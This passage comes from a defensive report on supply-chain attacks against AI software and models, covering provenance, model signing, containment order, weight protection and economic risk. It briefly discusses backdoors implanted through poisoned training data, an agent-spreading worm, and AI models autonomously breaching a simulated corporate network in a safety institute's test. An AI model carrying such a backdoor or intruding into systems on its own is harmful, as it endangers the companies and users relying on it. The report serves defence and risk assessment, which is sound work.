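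Solarin and colleagues tried to automatically rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries and compare the results with the published versions. For npm packages without provenance records, they found the source and completed a build in 50.9% of cases. Of those builds, 52.9% matched the published package, ignoring differences that can't affect how it runs, so they could verify only about 27% of these packages. The equivalent figure for Crates.io, the registry for the Rust programming language, is about 65%, partly because its packages include source information.

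Packages with provenance records were easier to verify by rebuilding, but mostly because careful projects adopt such records. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the records, using them raised the share they could verify by at most 3.6 percentage points. A record may omit the versions of the build tools, and some records listed a different version of the source from the one used to build the package.

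### Signing a model

A model consists of many files, so CoSAI recommends signing a manifest that lists every file's hash. The user's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented a common format for this in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that automatically signs models when developers upload them.

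A signed manifest protects users from whoever stores and distributes the model. If the intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 had altered a signed model, anyone who checked the signature would have noticed. But the signature has to cover the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign only the weights, so an attacker can still change the templates and settings, and that signing everything is rare on open model stores.

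CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. A signature can't reveal a backdoor that the model learned in training, and the publisher may not know about the backdoor. In CoSAI's more advanced schemes, developers link a model's signature to those of the models it derives from and add signed claims about its training data and test results. The signature on a claim shows who made it, but users still have to decide whether to believe it.

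Some companies also keep an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets, software libraries and settings. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) distinguishes it from a model card, which mainly describes a model's behavior and purpose. The list is most useful after an attack. When malware got into Mistral AI's Python package in May, a company with complete lists could have looked up which of its products contained that package. But missing or inaccurate information makes the list less useful, and tools that generate it from a model card can't add what the developer left out of the card.

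### Why a model is harder to rebuild

People who run models on their own computers usually use a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. A third party often makes the copy, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the file. The necessary weights and calibration data seemed to be available for 148 repositories, but none fully described the software build that made the copy, and the file format has no place to record the build.

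These details matter because processors can round differently. When computing a × b + c, one may round once at the end, while another rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. The tiny difference can change how the program scales a block of weights, which changes the contents of the file. Two honest people can therefore produce different copies, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

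Fuller records would solve much of this. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories, and succeeded with only one using the published descriptions alone. When they also fixed the rounding method and used the publisher's exact settings for each part of the model, they recreated seven on ordinary PC processors. They still needed the publisher's calibration file, because their attempts to recompute one gave slightly different numbers. In a test on one model, fixing the rounding method had no measurable effect on quality.

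Training is harder to repeat because it involves far more arithmetic, and the order of additions can change the result because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors often change the order from one run to the next. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), training runs with the same starting model and random seed diverged at the third step.

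Developers can force the processors to calculate in a fixed order. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose entire training anyone can repeat bit for bit, using the published data and the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every 100 steps. This made the main calculations several times slower than usual. Larger developers may be able to do it with less slowdown. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's training system is deterministic from end to end, and fixing the order when running models reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20% in one case. These results support the view in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) that exact reproducibility is "a tractable engineering problem".

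To repeat the training, an outsider also needs the training data, which most companies keep secret, and enough computing power. Checkpoints let the outsider test parts of the training without repeating all of it. If a run has 10,000 segments and someone tampered with one, repeating 100 segments chosen at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If someone tampered with 100 segments, the chance of finding at least one is about 63%. Repeating the training with poisoned data would reproduce the backdoor exactly, though an outsider who has the data can at least search it for poison.

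Attested training lets an insurer check how a model was trained without repeating the training. Special hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, much as a build service signs a provenance record. The insurer would then have to trust the hardware's maker, and the statement would be just as valid if the training data were poisoned.

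## How is an infection contained and cleaned up?

Provenance checks won't keep out every infected package, so the insurer also has to limit what malware can do once it gets in. Credential-stealing malware has to complete five steps before the attacker can use the stolen credentials, and each of the usual controls interrupts one or two of those steps. One of these controls, least privilege, gives each person and program only the access their task requires.

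| Step of the infection | Controls that can interrupt it |
|---|---|
| An infected version reaches the machine | Fixed versions, waiting periods |
| The malware runs | Blocked install scripts |
| It reads files and credentials | Sandboxes, least privilege |
| It sends them to the attacker | Limits on outgoing traffic |
| The attacker uses the credentials | Short-lived credentials, least privilege |

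### Keeping infected versions out

LiteLLM reports that the March 2026 attack did not affect users who ran its official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, because the image fixed the version of every package. Fixed versions would not have protected them in October, when the attackers also published infected images.

A version label guarantees the same code only if nobody can change what it refers to. The Trivy attackers pointed existing labels to malicious code, and GitHub's website then showed an "Immutable" badge next to them. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) therefore recommends specifying the hash of the source code instead of a label.

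Keeping a package at one version also keeps its old flaws. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that a median of 59 months passed between the first release with a flaw and the release that fixed it, and that many projects were then slow to install the fix. It advises developers to accept small updates automatically, but automatic updates also let in the infected versions that a worm publishes.

A waiting period is a compromise between the two. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, now waits three days by default before proposing a new release. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives the example of chalk and debug, two popular npm packages whose infected versions were available for about two hours in September 2025. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. Santos-Grueiro's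 reconstruction of npm attacks also supports a short wait.

Waiting to install new releases does little against malware that nobody notices. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, an informal survey on daniakash.pages.dev, estimates that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 well-known attacks, but not the attack on the software company SolarWinds, which went on for about nine months. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024.

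Few projects used Dependabot's waiting period while it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found that 135 (9%) had adopted the waiting period in its first ten months, usually with a seven-day delay. Another project had misspelled the setting, so its updates arrived without delay. The study did not measure whether the adopters had fewer infections.

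By default, Dependabot exempts security patches from the waiting period so that they aren't delayed. It identifies them from a database of known flaws, so an attacker can't skip the wait just by describing malware as a security fix.

The insurer also benefits when the maintainers of the packages it uses are careful. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) simulates what would happen if a few npm maintainers fixed the versions of their dependencies and reviewed every update. A malicious update that they caught would not reach the projects that depend on their packages. But the plan assumes that they review updates immediately and never miss malware. It would also require a change in how npm chooses versions.

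### Limiting what malware can reach

npm runs a package's install scripts automatically, with all the user's rights. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), only 2.2% of packages have such scripts, so a company can block them by default and approve the few it needs. The benefit could be large. In a study of PyPI, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found that 94.4% of malicious packages attacked during installation. Python's installer can avoid this by accepting only prebuilt packages, which run nothing while they are being installed.

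That share would fall if everyone blocked install scripts, because attackers can easily put the code elsewhere, as they did in the LiteLLM and MemTensor packages.

A sandbox still works in those cases because it limits the malware while it runs. For example, AgentWorm never survived in a sandbox that deleted the agent's files after each session. *NodeShield* (2025) describes a finer control, which restricts what each package in a JavaScript program may do as it runs. This control stopped 98.51% of the real supply-chain attacks in its test and 87.50% of attempts to exploit programming flaws. It can't stop a package from misusing access it legitimately needs.

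Least privilege matters most in the build pipeline, where the infected Trivy scanner gave attackers a route to LiteLLM's publishing token. LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* describes a plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that an infected scanner would have no access to the publishing token.

Attackers got around this in October because LiteLLM had given another tool far too much access. The tool ran agents that proposed code changes, but Wang reports that its GitHub token belonged to the organisation's owner and carried all the owner's rights. The attackers also didn't face a second login check, because GitHub treated the token as if the owner had already passed it. If the token could only propose changes, the attackers would still have needed someone to approve them.

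Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. A token that expires after ten minutes is useless to someone who buys the stolen data a month later. However, malware inside a pipeline can use the token immediately, as it did at TanStack.

Limits on outgoing traffic can keep stolen credentials from reaching the attacker. The malware in Trivy first sent the credentials to a web address that misspelled Aqua Security's name. A pipeline that could contact only approved addresses would have blocked that transfer. But the malware could also create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the data there. Most pipelines need access to GitHub, so a list of approved addresses would probably have allowed that upload.

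All these controls slow people down. An engineer may have to wait for a new release, request access to a repository, or find out why a sandbox blocked a harmless program. LiteLLM had relaxed its release rule for the sake of speed just before the October attack.

### OpenAI's response in May 2026

The infected TanStack packages of 11 May reached two employee devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, reports that the malware got into the source code repositories the two employees could use and took a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no sign that the malware took anything else or that anyone used the stolen credentials.

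OpenAI isolated the two devices and the employees' accounts, ended open login sessions, and replaced all credentials in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired an outside forensics firm.

The repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI used to sign its apps. Operating systems use these certificates to identify an app's developer, so a thief who had them could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI checked its published software for changes, found none, and began signing its apps with new certificates.

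OpenAI kept the old Mac certificate valid for another month, until 12 June, because cancelling it would have stopped people from installing genuine copies of the apps or opening them for the first time. It also arranged to block new notarizations, which are approvals Apple gives Mac apps after an automated check. A fake app signed with the old certificate would have lacked this approval, so a Mac would have blocked it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI planned to cancel the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

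After attackers published infected versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, on 31 March, OpenAI sped up its introduction of waiting periods and provenance checks. These controls would have prevented the later infection, but six weeks after the axios attack they had not reached the two employees' devices that were infected. The malware reached signing certificates through those devices, which suggests that OpenAI could also have applied least privilege more strictly, for example by keeping the certificates in a separate signing system.

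This account comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to reassure its customers. Even so, the company admits that its rollout was incomplete and that the attackers reached signing material for four operating systems.

### How clean-up goes wrong

After the first Trivy break-in, Aqua Security took a few days to replace the credentials. According to a statement quoted in Briefly's *Aqua's Trivy Vulnerability Scanner Hit by Supply Chain Attack*, as long as one old token still worked, the attacker could use it to read the new credentials, so replacing the others did not lock the attacker out.

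Aqua contained the malicious Trivy release of 19 March in about three hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March, published two more malicious versions and made some of the company's private repositories public. The attacks did not affect Aqua's commercial products, which run in a separate environment and take in changes to the free version only after a delay and a security review.

A company can easily miss a credential. If it has 200 to replace and a 99% chance of dealing correctly with each, it has only about a 13% chance of getting them all right. LiteLLM had identified its exposed master key as one to cancel, so better detection would not have helped. Someone needed to try the old key afterwards to confirm that it no longer worked.

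Attackers also remove evidence. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that in October the LiteLLM attacker used two pipeline runs to steal tokens and deleted the records of both runs minutes later. On the day of the malicious release, the attacker deleted more records within 15 minutes of publishing it.

Removing the original malware may leave copies elsewhere. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found at least 1,577 malicious packages for the programming language Go that had been available through a download service and were later gone from GitHub. Tests showed that the service could keep supplying such packages after GitHub's copy had disappeared. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found over 4,500 malicious packages in mirrors, which are other organisations' copies of PyPI. A company that keeps its own mirror or cache has to clean it too.

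Cancelling a stolen token immediately can be the wrong response while the malware is still running, because some worms are built to destroy the victim's files when this happens. GitLab found that the November 2025 version of Shai-Hulud destroyed the user's files if it lost access to both GitHub and npm. It warned that if the two services cancelled stolen tokens in bulk, thousands of machines could lose data at the same time. The Tensorlake malware had a similar trigger.

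### A safe order of steps

These failures suggest an order for the clean-up.

1. **Stop the infected machines.** A program that is not running can't delete files. Unplugging the network cable is not enough, because the malware may treat a lost connection like a cancelled token. A company can pause a virtual machine and keep everything in its memory. Cutting the power to a laptop loses the memory, which may contain evidence, but protects the disk.
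2. **Block new releases and save the logs.** This keeps a worm from publishing more infected packages and an attacker from deleting the records. It can happen at the same time as step 1.
3. **Cancel every old credential the malware could have read, from a clean machine.** Administrator accounts and tokens that can read or create other credentials come first. The company also has to end open sessions, since these may continue after a password change.
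4. **Rebuild the machines and check what the attacker could have changed.** This includes hooks in coding assistants' settings, release jobs, caches and the company's own packages.
5. **Issue new credentials to the clean systems.** Doing this earlier risks repeating Trivy's mistake.
6. **Test that the old credentials fail, then allow releases again.**

This order leaves a short gap when the machines are off but the thief can still use the stolen tokens. The gap should last only minutes, because thieves may try stolen logins within hours, as they did after the October LiteLLM release.

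The staff also need a communication channel that the attacker can't read. In a CISA exercise, a team playing the attackers read the security staff's e-mail to find out whether anyone had noticed them, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026).

Cancelling every credential at once stops a lot of legitimate work, which may be why companies do it gradually. In October LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account and treated all its credentials as stolen. Even then, the infected container images stayed up for almost an hour after PyPI froze the package, because the team had to wake the people who could remove them. Keeping a list of all credentials and rehearsing their cancellation would shorten the interruption.

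### Protecting model weights

A company can't revoke stolen model weights the way it can replace stolen credentials. Whoever has copied the weights can run them indefinitely and train away the model's refusals. The weights of an advanced model are therefore among the most valuable things that malware could steal from an AI company.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, sets out five security levels for model weights, each meant to withstand a stronger kind of attacker than the last.

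| Level | Attackers it should stop | Effort comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

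RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It mainly recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people use the weights, and restricting the software for doing so. It expected that protecting weights against the most capable states would take years of further investment.

Model weights are easier to protect from theft because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the company limits all outgoing traffic from the system that stores the weights to one megabyte a second, the copy takes more than 11 days, which gives the company far more time to notice.

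Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced such a limit. The limit is practical because a model's text answers contain little data. A thousand users who each receive 200 bytes of text a second need only 0.2 megabytes a second in total. A service that produces video would need a much higher limit. A thief could halve the time needed to steal the weights by storing each one in half a byte, with some loss of quality.

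The limit does not help against credential theft, because a key can be very short. Protecting credentials requires a list of approved destinations, which has the weakness that Trivy's malware exploited.

### Do the controls hold against attackers using AI?

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network, Zero Energy, took five months to build and followed many recommended security practices. Its builders left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find their own.

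GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a separate test on real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

The institute had turned off the safeguards that limit hacking by the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore good evidence of how well the models find a way through a network, but weak evidence of whether they could do it while somebody was trying to stop them.

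Active defenders might make a large difference. In 2026 a CISA team of human intruders attacked two organisations at once. At one, a water company, staff noticed the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, a government organisation, the real warnings were lost among thousands of false alarms and nobody responded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took over five hours, so a team as quick as the water company's would have had time to act if it had noticed the attack.

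Accounts of the exercise differ on how much the quick response achieved. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the water company stopped the intruders from going further, but IntelFusions reports that the intruders eventually took over the main Windows network at both organisations. If IntelFusions is right, isolating a few machines only delayed them.

The low price also lets attackers try repeatedly. If defenders stopped nine out of ten attempts, an attacker who paid $168 per attempt would still expect to get in for about $1,700. Failed attempts might alert the defenders and make later ones harder, but an attacker could also spread the attempts over ten companies. A run on Zero Energy takes so little money and time that it fits RAND's lowest category of attacker, whose methods were supposed to be basic. A company that chose its security level based on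 who could afford to attack it may need to reconsider that level.

This change should do least to weaken controls that remove something from a machine, because even a clever attacker cannot steal a publishing token from a laptop that doesn't have one. But Zero Energy also had strong controls, and the models found combinations of weaknesses that its builders had missed. Least privilege works only where the real permissions match the intended ones, which they did not at LiteLLM.

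Defenders can also use AI, most clearly to find malicious packages. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a machine-learning detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. On average, it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms a day, so more than half its warnings were correct. PyGuard, the scanner in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, takes about 34 seconds per package. One copy could check roughly 2,500 packages a day, about as many as the other study collected daily. A three-day waiting period leaves time for many such scans, so the two defences work well together.

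Flaws take longer to fix than to find. The security company Trail of Bits, in partnership with OpenAI, recently helped LiteLLM find flaws and propose fixes, but LiteLLM expected to need three to four weeks to release all the fixes. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and LiteLLM warns that AI agents can use that information to build an attack before users have upgraded. LiteLLM now distributes fixes for its most severe flaws privately before making them public.

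This makes delaying security patches more dangerous for the insurer than it used to be. The insurer can still wait three days to install ordinary updates, but it should aim to install patches for serious flaws on the day they come out.

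## How could infected AI systems harm a national economy?

Most infections disrupt one company's work for some days and force it to replace many credentials. A national economy suffers only if the harm is very large, reaches many companies at once, or changes how people behave. Infected AI systems could cause such harm by interrupting services, leaking trade secrets or corrupting decisions, and fear of infection could slow the adoption of useful AI. Malware has already interrupted services on a national scale, but through ordinary business software rather than AI systems. Thieves have taken data from an important AI supplier. Corrupted decisions have so far appeared only in tests, and the claim that fear would slow adoption still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

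### Interrupted services

The costliest known case, NotPetya, is older than today's AI systems, but it began with the kind of attack that later hit LiteLLM. In 2017 hackers took over the update servers of the small Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, a tax program used by most businesses in Ukraine. On 27 June they used the servers to release a worm, which spread through company networks using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows and scrambled the disks of the machines it reached. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their files back. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack.

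The worm spread beyond Ukraine because foreign companies had offices there. Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired reports that the shipping company Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odessa. Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, lost almost its whole network and had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It recovered a vital part of its network records only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one machine before the worm reached it. Meanwhile, employees took bookings through WhatsApp and personal e-mail accounts. An insurer that had replaced most of its claims staff with an AI agent might have nobody left who could improvise like this.

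The usual figure for NotPetya's worldwide cost is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to Greenberg. The White House did not publish its calculation. Greenberg lists losses of $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at the building-materials company Saint-Gobain, $300 million at Maersk, $188 million at Mondelez and $129 million at Reckitt Benckiser. These add up to about $2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the White House figure.

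Losses among the infected companies' customers may account for much of the rest. In a study of NotPetya for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the economists Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva found that the damage spread from the infected companies to their customers and magnified the initial fall in profits about fourfold. That makes $10 billion plausible, but it remains a rough estimate.

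No infected AI system is known to have caused anything similar, but some AI packages are at least as widespread as M.E.Doc was. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) cites an estimate that 36% of cloud environments contain LiteLLM. The malware of March 2026 stole credentials but left its victims' systems running. The attackers could have chosen to do more damage, since they erased files on Iranian systems the same week.

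### Stolen secrets at Mercor

An infected package can expose the secrets of several AI developers through one supplier, as the case of Mercor shows. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce and check the material that AI models learn from. At the time of the LiteLLM attack, Mercor's customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and investors had valued the company at $10 billion. The training material is sensitive because it can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its models and how it grades their answers.

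Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts on 25 June, confirms that the LiteLLM malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and that the intruder downloaded data. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, although by its own dates the intruder had access for up to six days. The company told its staff about the incident on 31 March. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) calls Mercor the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of the campaign.

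A group using the name of Lapsus$, a well-known extortion gang, then offered Mercor's data for sale. The group's claims went much further than the company's. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor didn't answer specific questions about the group's claims. The first lawsuit also gave a higher figure than the official count later published in the State of Indiana's list of data breaches.

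| | What thieves, plaintiffs or unconfirmed reports claimed | What Mercor or officials confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Up to 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database | An intruder downloaded data, but Mercor gave no amount |
| People affected | More than 40,000 | 21,677 |
| Customers' secrets | Datasets and details of secret AI projects | A "very limited" effect on customer information |
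| Attacker | Lapsus$ | An unnamed intruder who got in through LiteLLM |

The thieves published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the thieves had some of Mercor's data, but they aren't evidence of a four-terabyte theft. The Next Web presents that figure as Mercor's finding, but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. The attacker's identity is also doubtful. *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor*, a repost of Wired's April 2026 report, quotes Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future saying that "absolutely nothing" connected the sale to the original Lapsus$.

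The plaintiffs' figure of 40,000 dates from 1 April, long before Mercor finished its investigation, so the later count of 21,677 is more reliable. That is about 0.4% of Mercor's nearly five million experts, so Mercor (2026) had some basis for calling those affected "a very limited subset". The small share does not lessen the harm to the people whose sensitive information the intruder took.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. According to *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026), contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, and Mercor looked for other work for them. OpenAI investigated whether its training data had leaked but kept its projects going. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship after a security review. Mercor nevertheless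 said on 25 June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with the company over the previous few months. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor no longer considered Meta a frontier lab.

Mercor itself recovered quickly. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $500 million in September 2025 to over $2 billion in June 2026. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that by November investors valued the company at twice as much as a year earlier.

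However, a rising valuation is a poor measure of the harm to others. Some contractors lost work, and thousands of people have to watch for identity theft. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* counts at least seven class actions by late April. Mercor denies the allegations. The AI developers could lose the most if a competitor learned their methods, but according to Wired, it was unclear whether the data would help one. The developers still have their own copies, so the theft did not interrupt their work. If it did help a rival, the harm would appear later as a smaller lead over that rival and would be hard to trace to March 2026.

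### Corrupted decisions

A backdoored model could also keep working while making bad decisions, though the only confirmed examples come from tests. Some older cases show how much damage bad inputs or faulty software can do when programs act automatically.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Within minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 share index lost about $136 billion in market value, partly because trading programs acted on the news. Prices recovered almost as quickly once the agency denied the story. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty update made its software send many unintended orders. Neither case involved malware in an AI model, but trading agents that read the news and pass text to one another could make similar mistakes, and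 an attacker could choose when those mistakes happen.

Errors that build up slowly might be more expensive than a sudden crash, because a crash attracts attention. Suppose a group of lenders uses one model to approve $100 billion of loans a year, and poisoned training data raises the share that default from 2% to 3%. If the lenders recover half the money, the extra loss is $500 million a year. Borrowers may take many months to default, and the lenders would keep using the model until then. A lender often notices a problem when its losses are higher than its competitors', but this check would fail if the competitors used the same model.

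### Lost trust

Infections could also deter uninfected companies from using AI, and even a small loss of confidence could cost more than the damage to infected machines. Suppose AI would raise annual output by 0.5% in a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American one. If fear of infection delayed that gain by a year, the country would lose $150 billion of output, 15 times the usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya.

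There is little evidence for such a reaction. Mercor lost Meta as a customer over a breach, but its other big customers stayed and its revenue kept growing. A year of package worms has not visibly slowed AI adoption. Delay can also be worthwhile. If the insurer waits to let its agent pay claims until it has limited what a malicious e-mail can make the agent do, it gives up some savings now to avoid a larger loss later.

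### A thousand firms and one supplier

If a thousand firms each face a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to malware, their expected total loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million a year. The expected loss is the same whether the firms' risks are independent or all come from one supplier that has a 1% chance of infecting every firm. But the shared supplier creates a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion loss, which would be almost impossible if the risks were independent.

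| | Separate risks | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of a year with no loss | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than $200 million | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance of losing $10 billion | Practically zero | 1% |

If firms face separate risks, about ten are hit in a typical year, and an insurer can collect premiums to cover their losses. If they all depend on one supplier, the risk is easy to overlook because no firms are hit in most years, but the chance of losing $10 billion at once is nearly 10% over ten years.

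The averages are equal only if a firm loses the same amount whether it is attacked alone or as one of a thousand. A simultaneous attack would probably cost each firm more, because the firms would compete for the same repair specialists and their customers couldn't turn to a competitor that was also offline. If this doubled each firm's loss, the expected cost of the shared risk would rise to $200 million a year, and the worst case to $20 billion.

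A big supplier, however, can often afford better security than its customers. If it reduced the yearly chance of an infection from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $10 million, a tenth of what the firms would lose separately. The worst case would still be $10 billion. A government might reasonably accept that trade, but it would also need a plan for the rare year in which the supplier is infected.

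Dividing the firms between two suppliers should make the largest loss less likely. If each supplier has an independent 1% chance of infection, the chance of losing $5 billion is about 2% and the chance of losing $10 billion is only 0.01%. But if both suppliers build on the same software package, one infection can still reach all the firms. Competing inference engines ended up with the same flaw when their developers copied unsafe code from one project to another. A regulator that counts only the companies selling AI models could therefore overestimate how well an economy has spread its risk.

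Data breaches already show how an attack on one widely used system can harm many people. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* counts 1,969 breaches in the United States in the first half of 2026, affecting at least 343 million people. A single breach, at the learning platform Canvas, affected nearly 80% of those people because schools across the country use the platform.

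### What central banks and insurers have estimated

Financial authorities are concerned that many firms depend on the same AI suppliers. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three companies accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that relying on a few AI providers could create risks for the whole financial system, especially if firms couldn't switch providers quickly. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, had raised a similar concern in November 2024.

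Estimates of the possible losses vary widely. In April 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated the extreme losses a company might suffer from a cyber incident at $2.5 billion, more than four times the 2017 level. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated in 2018 that a three-to-six-day outage at a leading cloud provider would cost American businesses about $7 billion to $15 billion. In 2023 it modelled a hypothetical attack on a major payments system that would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, well under 1% of world output for the period. That figure was an average of three versions of the scenario, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

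The cloud scenario is the closest of these to an infected AI supplier, and a real accident supports its order of magnitude. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The outage insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, suffered $5.4 billion in direct losses. The update contained no malware, and administrators could repair each machine by deleting one file, but an attacker would have had good reason to make the repair harder.

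The payments scenario is less relevant to AI because it assumes that an attack disables a service that much of the economy depends on and that has no good substitute. An attack on a model provider would cause comparable losses only if businesses depended on the provider as heavily, which is possible but not yet true of most businesses.

### State-backed attackers

The calculation with separate risks also assumes that infections happen at unrelated times. But an attacker with secret access to many companies can use it everywhere on the same day. Governments are the most likely to have the patience to wait for that day, and one was willing to cause indiscriminate damage with NotPetya.

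North Korea has used the same kind of access to make money. On 29 July 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, attributed the compromises of four npm packages (axios, chalk, debug and the little-used typo-crypto) to one North Korea-linked group, often called BlueNoroff, in *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*. The group had put malware into typo-crypto in March 2025, apparently as a rehearsal. For the other three, it deceived a trusted maintainer to gain access and then published a malicious update.

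AWS made these attributions with medium confidence, based on reused code, similar methods and technical traces of the servers that controlled the malware. Others had already linked the axios attack to the group, so only the other three attributions were new. The attributions should be treated with caution because criminals can copy one another's code and methods.

The chalk and debug attack shows how quickly such an attacker can reach a large part of an economy. AWS cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the malicious versions affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. AWS believes the group wanted money. A thief usually benefits if the victim's business keeps running, at least until the theft is complete. But a government whose hackers have broken in to steal could order them to destroy data instead, and defenders couldn't tell in advance which it would choose.

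Some attackers spend months maintaining a useful package or contributing to someone else's project. AWS writes that these attackers treat "legitimacy as an asset to be spent once". Its example is XZ Utils, a common compression tool in which an unidentified attacker planted a backdoor after gaining the maintainer's trust.

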